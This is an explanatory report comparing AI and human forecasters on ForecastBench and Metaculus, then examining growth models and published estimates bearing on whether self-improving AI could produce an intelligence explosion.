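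The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. Lower scores are better. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, from October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later put the gap at 0.017, or about a year of AI progress. By July 2026, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters, the best of them from the company Cassi AI.

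Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, in which the forecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. Normally they discuss questions in teams and keep revising. The institute itself warns that its statistical adjustment for the age of these scores becomes less reliable with time.

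Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026 and found none that reliably beat the market price. The median forecast of human superforecasters did not clearly beat it either.

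The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human scores by having professionals and AI systems (bots) answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the following scores for the bot team against the professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant lead for professionals? |
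|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the team of the ten best bots, so adding weaker forecasters did not help.

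*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported in September that an AI system had also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares such tournaments to exhibitions rather than strict head-to-head tests. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks AI's main advantage is the speed of its research. A language model can do in half an hour what would take de Neufville a week, such as reading election results in Amharic.

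On short-term questions, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people but have not clearly overtaken them. The systems may be close to a limit that no forecaster can pass, or they may have reached the human level and still be improving. Two seasons of near-equal results are not enough to tell which.

### Steering instead of predicting

An agent that wants a particular result doesn't need to predict as far ahead if it can correct its course more often. To keep the pinball on course for 100 bounces from the launch alone, a player would have to aim to within about 10⁻⁷² metres, which is impossible. If the player could nudge the ball after every bounce, each correction would only have to be accurate to within 0.2 millimetres to keep the error at the next disk below 1 millimetre. With corrections only after every third bounce, each would have to be accurate to within 0.008 millimetres.

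Sensitivity to small changes can even help someone steer a chaotic system, because small pushes have large effects. In 1985 a NASA spacecraft reached the comet Giacobini-Zinner with very little fuel. Controllers had sent it past the Moon several times, and the Moon's gravity turned small corrections into large changes of course.

Steering a system still requires short-range predictions, constant contact with the system and enough power to influence it. AI Impacts notes that anyone who wanted to control the weather would have to adjust their methods every day as new errors grew. In human affairs, other people are also steering, and they may steer in the opposite direction.

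Agents can also avoid chaotic situations. Skilled pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, then aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. They score well without predicting how the ball would bounce between the disks. Much of engineering and law is also meant to avoid unpredictable situations. For example, a company that can't predict next year's fuel price can sign a contract that fixes the price it pays.

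In a contest, an agent only has to predict slightly better than its rivals. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) writes that the founder of an AI forecasting company said its system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months of trading on a prediction market. Such a gain wouldn't require great foresight. A gambler who wins 55 percent of even-money bets, and stakes a tenth of the available money each time, would typically need about 2,200 bets to match it, or ten a day. In practice, large bets are hard to place because they move the price. The founder's story also doesn't show how many others tried this and lost.

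### Does long-term planning need less intelligence?

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that extra intelligence helps less as plans reach further into the future. A complex model can do much better than a simple one at short forecasts, but both become less accurate as the forecast gets longer, until neither beats a rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to be far better than people at engineering but not at running companies or countries. They doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have a large advantage over a competitor with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

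Barak and Edelman cite the average scores of Swedish men on a military entrance test, where 5 is roughly the average for all men. Doctors averaged 7.4, economists 7.0, and lawyers and judges 6.8. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, members of parliament 6.4 and mayors 6.2. Barak and Edelman argue that if long-term decisions depended mainly on the kind of intelligence this test measures, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of scores.

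These figures only weakly support the argument. Medical schools select students by academic results, while voters and company boards also care about charisma, experience and connections. AI Impacts suggests that a trade-off between intelligence and such qualities could explain the data. Among company heads, average scores also rise with company size, from 5.8 in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 6.7 in the largest group. A comparison among people is also little guide to how a system that thinks much faster than any of them would perform.

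The mathematics of chaos supports Barak and Edelman on distant forecasts. If errors double every day and a half, an agent with half its rival's starting error can forecast only a day and a half further ahead, and beyond that neither can make a useful forecast. Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, had earlier found that experts' political forecasts fell towards chance about five years ahead. But an extra day and a half of forecasting can be very valuable to someone trading electricity or moving ships before a storm.

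The argument is weaker for plans that an agent can revise. Most chief executives revise their long-term strategies as they see the results of their decisions. The firm run by AI could therefore gain from speed even if it had no better foresight. If a human chief executive needed a day to approve each change and an AI system needed a minute, the AI firm could make many more corrections in the same time. This advantage would shrink if the results took months to arrive.

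Barak and Edelman also argue that long-term planning is hard to train. If each step of a plan has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end, only 0.004 percent of 1,000-step attempts avoid one, so reinforcement learning has almost no successes to learn from. They wrote when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. Scoring intermediate steps can reduce the problem when someone can tell which steps are good.

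Heninger accepts that extra intelligence helps less in chaotic systems, but doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. People are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and intelligence still gives some advantage in chaotic systems. The forecasting contests of 2026 can't settle this disagreement, because most of their questions resolve within months. A direct test would have people and AI systems run similar organisations for several years, and the models of 2026 are too new for anyone to have completed such a test.

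## How self-improvement could multiply intelligence

Many limits on AI apply only to a particular program or training method. A finished model has a fixed chance of solving a given problem on each attempt, and a scaling law describes the returns from one way of training. A better training method can change both the chance of success and the returns, as it did for the language model Chinchilla.

Recursive self-improvement is the main reply to sceptics because it changes the program. If an AI system designs a successor that learns more from each calculation, we can infer little about the successor's limits from those of the old system. Good expected a series of such machines to far surpass human intelligence. No redesign would let a program solve the halting problem, recover information that its data do not contain or send signals faster than light, but those limits leave a lot of room above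 human ability. How far self-improving systems could go within them depends on how much each system improves on the last and how long each improvement takes.

### Three feedback loops

AI systems could speed up their own development through better software, better chips or more chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a different delay for each loop:

| Loop | What AI systems would do | Main delay |
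|---|---|---|
| Software | Find better training methods, data and ways to use finished models | Training a new model: about three months |
| Chip technology | Design better chips and manufacturing methods | Adapting factories and making new chips: many months |
| Chip production | Build and run more chip factories, using robots | Building factories: years |

In the software loop, an AI system finds a way to get the same result with less calculation. The same computers can then run more copies of the system or train a better one, which then look for the next improvement. Forethought expects this loop to start first because the work is entirely digital and AI companies can produce the training data themselves. Chip designers also work on computers, but much of their expertise passes from master to apprentice at other companies, and they have to test ideas on physical hardware. The chip production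 loop would need robots that can mine materials and build factories, and robotics has advanced relatively slowly.

The two hardware loops could still matter if software research runs out of improvements. In one scenario that Forethought considers plausible, software becomes about a thousand times more efficient and then stalls, after which chips and factories drive slower growth. In another, progress accelerates only after robots take over chip production. As long as they have materials, twice as many robots can build twice as many new robots in the same time, so the number of robots could grow exponentially without new ideas.

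### The standard growth model

Several recent models of self-improvement start from a formula that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive researchers are.

The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β is above zero and accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays fixed, each doubling of A takes 41 percent longer than the last. Technology can still grow exponentially if the number of researchers does too, which is how Jones explained steady growth in the past.

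Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. If a computer with capacity C runs them, and A is their efficiency, then L = CA. Doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computer can run. Putting this into the formula gives

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If the hardware stays the same, δC^λ is a constant, k, and the formula becomes

dA/dt = kA^p, with p = 1 + λ − β

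The returns to research effort, r, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. It is a different quantity from the exponent p, and in this model it equals λ/β. To see why r = λ/β, suppose that the number of researchers grows exponentially and keeps A growing at a constant percentage rate. L^λ and A^β must then grow at the same rate. Each doubling of L multiplies L^λ by 2^λ, so A must double λ/β times to multiply A^β by the same factor.

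The two numbers pass 1 together, because p − 1 = λ − β = β(r − 1). Both are above 1 when λ is larger than β. But r alone does not determine how fast growth accelerates, as the last two rows of this table show:

| λ | β | r | p | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 141% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.25 | 84% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 71% |

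### Below, at and above the threshold

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the threshold with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles, so the same computer can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four systems need four and a half months, so efficiency keeps rising but each doubling takes longer than the last.

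If the second doubling takes only three papers, two systems finish them in a month and a half. If the number of papers rises by half again, the third doubling takes just over a month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, so any number of doublings takes at most eight months in total. At the threshold, the number of papers doubles each time, and every doubling takes two months.

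The equation shows the same three kinds of growth. When p is below 1, A grows as a power of time, for example as the square of time when p is 0.5. When p equals 1, A grows exponentially. When p is above 1, A becomes infinite after a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. If A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 100 percent a year, this takes two years for p = 1.5 and ten years for p = 1.1.

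Growth below the threshold can still be fast for a while. Suppose the first doubling takes a month and λ is 1. With r = 0.7, Forethought calculates that the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises 32-fold in about ten months. With r = 3, the next doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and efficiency in the equation becomes infinite after about 82 days.

Since A measures efficiency, the equation describes a growing number of equally capable researchers rather than smarter ones. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion". He treats the model as something of a lower bound because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

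The step L = CA may be too generous, however. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the singularity*, defend it against a commenter who objects that clones share the same blind spots. Kirk-Giannini replies with the example of an imaginary engineer called Ava. A company has to hire less talented people as it grows, but every copy of Ava would be as good as the original and could learn a different speciality. The commenter accepts this for a few copies, but thinks a company staffed only by Avas would be a "literal groupthink factory".

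The answer to this disagreement can determine which side of the threshold a system is on. If useful labour grows only as (CA)^γ, with γ below 1, then p becomes 1 + γλ − β. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.7, p is 1.1 if copies are as useful as new researchers (γ = 1). If γ is 0.8, p falls to 0.94 and there is no explosion. γ is probably below 1 unless developers can make the copies differ from one another, for the same reason that votes from copies of one model add little when their errors are correlated.

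### Solomonoff's infinity in year 4

Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched AI as a field, was an early author of such a model. In a simplified version that Ord retells, computers become twice as fast every two years, and AI systems running on them take over the research that makes this possible. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The total is

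2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

By the end of year 4, the computers have doubled in speed infinitely many times.

The original model, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), also included money. In it, the price of computing halved every four years at first, then faster as AI researchers joined the human ones. If yearly spending was enough, at the starting price, to buy a machine equal to the whole community of computer scientists, the equations reached infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget they took about 11 years, and with a hundredth, a little over 21, less than five times as long as with the full budget. Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, and warned that such results usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations". But he expected the research community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

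Suppose instead that each doubling takes at least three months, about as long as Forethought allows for training a new model. The first four doublings still end after 3.75 years. From then on, the computers double in speed every three months, which adds 25 doublings by year 10, for a total of 29.

| Doublings | Total increase in speed | Year reached without a floor | Year reached with a three-month floor |
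|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 times | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 times | 3.875 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 3.996 | 5.25 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | just before 4 | 7.75 |
| 29 | about 537 million times | just before 4 | 10 |

The floor makes the increase finite, but 537 million is still enormous. To keep to the original schedule, the AI researchers would have to complete the tenth doubling in 34 hours and the twenty-ninth in about a quarter of a second. Even the slower schedule might not last until year 10. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip technology can improve by about six orders of magnitude before it reaches Landauer's limit, and this example uses all six before year 8.

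### Ord's theorem on generation time

Ord generalises this point to any loop that works in steps. The generation time is how long one turn of the loop takes, from one system to its improved successor. He proves that capability reaches infinity by some finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

1. The generation times, added up over infinitely many turns, come to a finite total.
2. The gains, added up over the same turns, exceed every finite level.

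Each turn adds a finite amount, so reaching infinity by the date requires infinitely many turns. They can all fit in before then only if their lengths shrink towards zero fast enough. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who divided a journey into infinitely many shorter and shorter parts.

Generation times can shrink toward zero and still fail the condition, because their sum can be infinite. If they are 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total passes ten years after about 12,000 generations and grows without limit. Only finitely many generations then fit before any given date, so capability stays finite on every date, even if each generation improves on the last by an astronomical factor. But if generation n takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, all the generations together take about 101 years. Capability then reaches infinity within that time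 even if the gains shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

The standard growth equation assumes that every improvement feeds back instantly, so it doesn't show how much generation time matters. For example, if dA/dt = A², starting from A = 1 with time in years, A reaches infinity after one year. If A instead becomes A + A² once a year, it goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The number of digits soon almost doubles every year, but A is always finite.

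Ord concludes that growth can easily be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. If a system's capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the one after, and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year but still be finite on every later date. Researchers cannot tell from a few years of measurements whether growth will reach infinity, because that depends on all future gains and generation times. A measured p above 1 is evidence of acceleration over the observed range, and weaker evidence about what happens later.

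Real generation times vary widely. Engineers might need decades to replace today's technology for printing chips and months to design a better training run, while an AI agent could rewrite its own instructions and tools in seconds. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly, because they leave the underlying model unchanged.

Developers could also use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. In an example from Forethought, a 30-fold gain lets them train a model ten times larger in a third of the time. This could greatly shorten the time between model generations, but Ord thinks it highly unlikely that this time could get arbitrarily close to zero.

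If generation times reach a minimum while each generation still improves by the same percentage, Ord expects progress to accelerate as AI systems replace human researchers and then settle into very fast exponential growth. Growth would later slow and level off. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

### Ceilings, and what an infinite result would mean

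Ord lists several ceilings at which self-improvement could stop:

| Ceiling | Why growth could stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and can't predict some chaotic systems |
| Resources | The solar system has one star, out of about 200 billion in the galaxy |
| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows |
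| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may be far below the best possible program |
| Training data | Some skills and facts are missing from any data the system can get |
| The starting system | Its flaws may stall progress before any other ceiling matters |

An intelligence explosion could end far below the level of a perfectly rational machine, although people who discuss such explosions often assume that they end only there. Two explosions that start from different systems could also end at different levels.

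A distant ceiling on growth is hard to detect in advance. A common equation for growth with a ceiling is dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling. When A is 1 percent of K, the percentage growth rate is still 99 percent of what it would be without a ceiling. It falls to 50 percent when A is half of K, which is only one doubling below the ceiling.

An AI system's intelligence could still be limited even if its software became infinitely efficient, so that a computer of fixed size could do any amount of useful calculation. Some of its abilities could remain below the human level. A language model with too little training text would still make avoidable errors, because extra calculation cannot replace missing data. Ord adds that infinite effective compute might not help with tasks that nobody can score reliably.

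Ord uses a distinction from physics to describe such cases. In 1916, Karl Schwarzschild's equations for a black hole gave an infinite result at its outer boundary. Physicists later showed that this result came from the choice of coordinates and that nothing becomes infinite there. An AI measure can behave the same way. For example, the average time between errors becomes infinite if a system stops making errors on one kind of task.

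### Chollet's objections and Yudkowsky's replies

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet begins by denying that general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. For example, if every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, no one can predict coin tosses better than chance, because even after a thousand heads in a row, tails is as likely as heads. Chollet concludes that every intelligence is specialised for particular problems, and human intelligence for being human.

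Yudkowsky replies that the real world has patterns, so its problems are not a random sample of all possible ones. His example is Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. The rule can learn the bias of any coin. For example, it starts at 50 percent and gives about 67 percent after 150 heads and 75 tails. But if heads and tails alternate, the rule stays near 50 percent, while a person notices the pattern and predicts every toss. A person is therefore a more general predictor than the rule, and the theorem doesn't prevent a machine from being more general than a person. This reply succeeds because an intelligence explosion would take place in a world with patterns.

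Chollet's stronger argument is that intelligence depends on its environment. A brain develops its abilities with the help of a body, other people and a culture, and children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human intelligence. People with exceptional IQs rarely gain exceptional power over the world. Chollet infers that improving an AI system's "brain" alone would achieve little.

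Yudkowsky answers that the most gifted people are a poor guide, because their brains differ only slightly from everyone else's. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster. Yudkowsky also points to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. That result disproves any general rule that a single system can't overtake a whole civilisation's knowledge of a subject. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games against itself. Chollet's argument has more force in medicine or physics, where the environment supplies results much more slowly.

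According to Mind Matters (2018), Chollet also argues that none of the billions of humans who have lived has individually designed an intelligence greater than their own. However, hardly any of them tried, and nobody had a computer until the twentieth century. Chollet accepts that civilisation as a whole may eventually build superhuman AI, so the relevant comparison is between a research community and many copies of an AI. Yudkowsky doubts that human groups are as capable as their size suggests. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of players who coordinated online. That is only one game, though, and chess is harder to divide among many people than research is.

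Chollet describes science as a system that improves itself without runaway progress. Discoveries give scientists better tools, but he thinks physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as it had in the previous 50 years. In the AI Podcast episode *François Chollet*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real, but says that improving one part of a system turns another part into a bottleneck.

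Yudkowsky points out that the world economy has grown exponentially because people keep finding ways around bottlenecks. He suggests that if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster, their field might advance only 50 times as fast, because they would still have to wait for experiments. The factor of 50 is a guess, but even a much smaller speedup would transform the field.

Chollet and Yudkowsky are partly measuring different things. Steady progress on one scale can be exponential on another, and there is no agreed unit for progress in physics. The history of science is also better evidence about how hard ideas are to find than about how fast automated researchers could multiply. A discovery in physics does not immediately produce more physicists, because a person needs more than twenty years to grow up and train. In the growth model, a more efficient AI program increases the number of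 researchers as soon as someone installs it, a feature that no earlier feedback loop in science had.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) examines the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that self-improvement would then take it far beyond that level. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often stops. For example, in 1960 three researchers fitted a hyperbolic curve to the world's population and found that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026, but the actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

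Thorstad also argues that ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved less than one. From 1971 to 2014 chip researchers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, as Moore's law predicts, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as at the start.

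The growth model already includes this effect as β, and falling research productivity alone does not rule out an explosion. The outcome depends on whether research labour grows faster than the difficulty of research. From 1971 to 2014, doubling every two years made chips about three million times better, while the effort needed for each doubling rose only 18-fold. If AI systems running on those chips had done the research, and their numbers had grown in proportion to the improvement, they would have had far more labour than they needed. This example leaves out factories and physical experiments, and does not show that software research would behave the same way.

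In an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad (2022) adds that exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear gains in performance. From 1972 to 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips increased by a factor of 33 million, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research that found linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

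The gains in chess and Go look linear partly because the researchers measured them in Elo points, a logarithmic scale. The weather example is harder to dismiss, because in a chaotic system, halving the initial error extends the forecast only by about the time errors take to double. An efficiency explosion could therefore still bring only modest gains in some abilities.

Thorstad is most persuasive when he examines the arguments for an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that each increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, Chalmers compared Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this single case comes from the beginning of computer science, when easy ideas were still plentiful, so it cannot show what happens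 after many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

Thorstad also criticises a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. In Bostrom's model, the rate at which intelligence grows equals design effort divided by the difficulty of further progress. He assumes that effort is proportional to intelligence and difficulty is inversely proportional to it, so the growth rate is proportional to the square of intelligence. This corresponds to p = 2 in the standard model, which requires both that researchers never duplicate each other's work and that ideas never become harder to find. Bostrom inferred the falling difficulty from Moore's law by assuming that research effort had stayed roughly constant, but it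 had risen 18-fold. This correction removes the support for Bostrom's growth rate, but the standard model still allows an explosion under much weaker assumptions.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson reply to recent critics by distinguishing a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much less vulnerable to the objections raised against the strong version. Ord similarly warns that progress doesn't have to accelerate without limit to be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast but didn't otherwise change the course of progress, society would have one year to adapt to a decade's worth of advances.

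## Whether the self-improvement loop is strong enough

The history of Moore's law gives a high value for r, the returns to research effort. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. That puts r at about 5, well above the threshold of 1. Thorstad nevertheless counts the 18-fold rise as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

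AI software may have a much lower r than chips did, and researchers have much worse data for estimating it. They disagree about whether a shortage of computers for experiments would stop the loop even if r were high enough.

### Estimates of r

When growth is steady, r is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and research effort also triples, r is 1. If effort grows only 2.3-fold a year, r is about 1.3.

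Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made this calculation for three areas of AI research and got central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after AI systems took over all the research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

Other researchers have found lower values. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares several estimates, including one by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought and one by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and adds a new estimate for the efficiency of running AI models.

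| Area | Who estimated it | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Running AI models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1. Even that range understates the uncertainty, because published estimates of algorithmic progress run from 1.6 to 60 times a year. If research effort triples each year, r would be 0.4 at the low estimate and 3.7 at the high one. The figures for research effort are also rough, because they often come from a company's total headcount, which includes people who do no research.

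These calculations also attribute to researchers progress that may have come from larger computers. Tadepalli cites Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old AI designs with and without particular innovations. Gundlach's team accounted for an efficiency gain of about 6,900 times between 2012 and 2023, but most of it came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the computer. Only a gain of about 2.6 times, or 9 percent a year, did not depend on the computer's size. Dividing that annual rate by the growth rate of research staff gives an r of about 0.1, far too low for an explosion on fixed hardware.

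Cunningham and colleagues suggest a reason to be cautious about that figure. Developers may have found methods that suit ever larger computers because they expected to have them. If the hardware stopped growing, developers would look for other kinds of improvement, and nobody knows how many they would find.

### Better researchers or more of them

The standard growth model treats a large enough number of weak researchers as equal to one brilliant researcher. Tadepalli points out that, under this model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible and replaces the single measure of AI progress with two. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do at all. Efficiency is how much research they do on those tasks per unit of compute.

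In this model, a software intelligence explosion requires both efficiency and capability to grow fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people delay everything else. If capability improves without efficiency, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and the number of automated researchers never grows.

Tadepalli estimates capability using METR's measure of the longest tasks that AI systems can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 percent of this growth to software. He then uses the times skilled people took on 96 of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that people still have to do. This gives a return of 3.45 for capability, compared with 1.07 for efficiency, and both have to exceed 1 for the loop to be strong enough.

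Both returns are very uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs. In 49 percent of them, both returns exceeded 1. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the range of inputs to cover the published evidence. A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency is growing would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

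The weakest step is probably generalizing from METR's tasks to a company's research. METR chose its tasks for testing, and 96 of them may be a poor guide to how much of a real laboratory's work consists of months-long projects. The model also leaves out experimental compute, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

### When experiments run out

AI companies use a lot of compute to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research and development compute for final training runs, and the rest for experiments. Even if a million automated researchers proposed brilliant ideas, they might have to wait to test them on the same computers.

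How serious this is depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose that researchers' pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. If companies respond by using 2 percent more compute per researcher, σ is 2. A common formula for the resulting research effort F, giving equal weight to compute K and labour L, is

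F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The next table keeps compute at 1 and increases labour, starting from a research effort of 1. When σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of K times L.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | Unlimited |

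When σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, extra labour can increase research effort only up to a limit. If σ is 0.5, for example, even an infinite number of researchers can only double the effort. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as the field advances, but in most industries they have become harder to find. When σ is above 1, there is no such limit, and the outcome again depends on r.

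Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research. They collected data on wages, staff, chip prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and they looked at how far the companies shifted towards it. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would remove the bottleneck.

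Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models. As those models grow, each useful experiment costs more, so cheaper chips do not necessarily allow more experiments. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

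Neither number deserves much confidence. The data include only 27 observations, one for each company and year. When the researchers changed how they calculated the price of compute, the estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold. They also had no direct data on research compute, so they relied on a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in 2024 that implies about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs.

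Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for the estimate of −0.10. Whitfill and Wu calculated research compute from training compute, then used training compute to help explain it, so it's not surprising that the formula fits the data almost perfectly. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

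Forethought's researchers give several reasons to doubt that limited compute would stop an intelligence explosion. Automated researchers could design experiments more carefully, catch bugs before a run starts and stop unpromising runs early. They could work on improvements that need little compute to test, such as better tools for finished models. More efficient algorithms would also reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size. Davidson adds that the largest training runs have grown so quickly that companies can now run far fewer experiments near that size than they could a decade ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

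Whitfill and Wu respond to the point about experiments needing less compute by arguing that better algorithms also make the largest models more powerful, and experiments have to keep up with those models. Davidson's historical argument is harder to answer, because it suggests that small experiments have been good enough so far. But its evidence comes from a period when total compute grew enormously, so it does not show what would happen if labour grew a thousandfold and compute stayed the same.

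### Choosing better experiments

If AI systems can learn more from each experiment, they need fewer experiments, which would help even if thinking could not replace experiments at all. In the row of the table where σ is 0, extra labour achieves nothing, but getting twice as much from each unit of compute doubles research effort if labour is plentiful.

Whitfill and Wu's second model includes a number for how much researchers can learn from experiments smaller than the largest models. They note that its size doesn't matter as long as it stays fixed, as it would if AI systems were no better than people at learning from these smaller experiments. If AI systems became better at this, the same computers would allow more useful experiments.

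Anthropic has compared its models with people on decisions about AI research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. These figures measure how often the model chose better, but not how much compute its choices would save.

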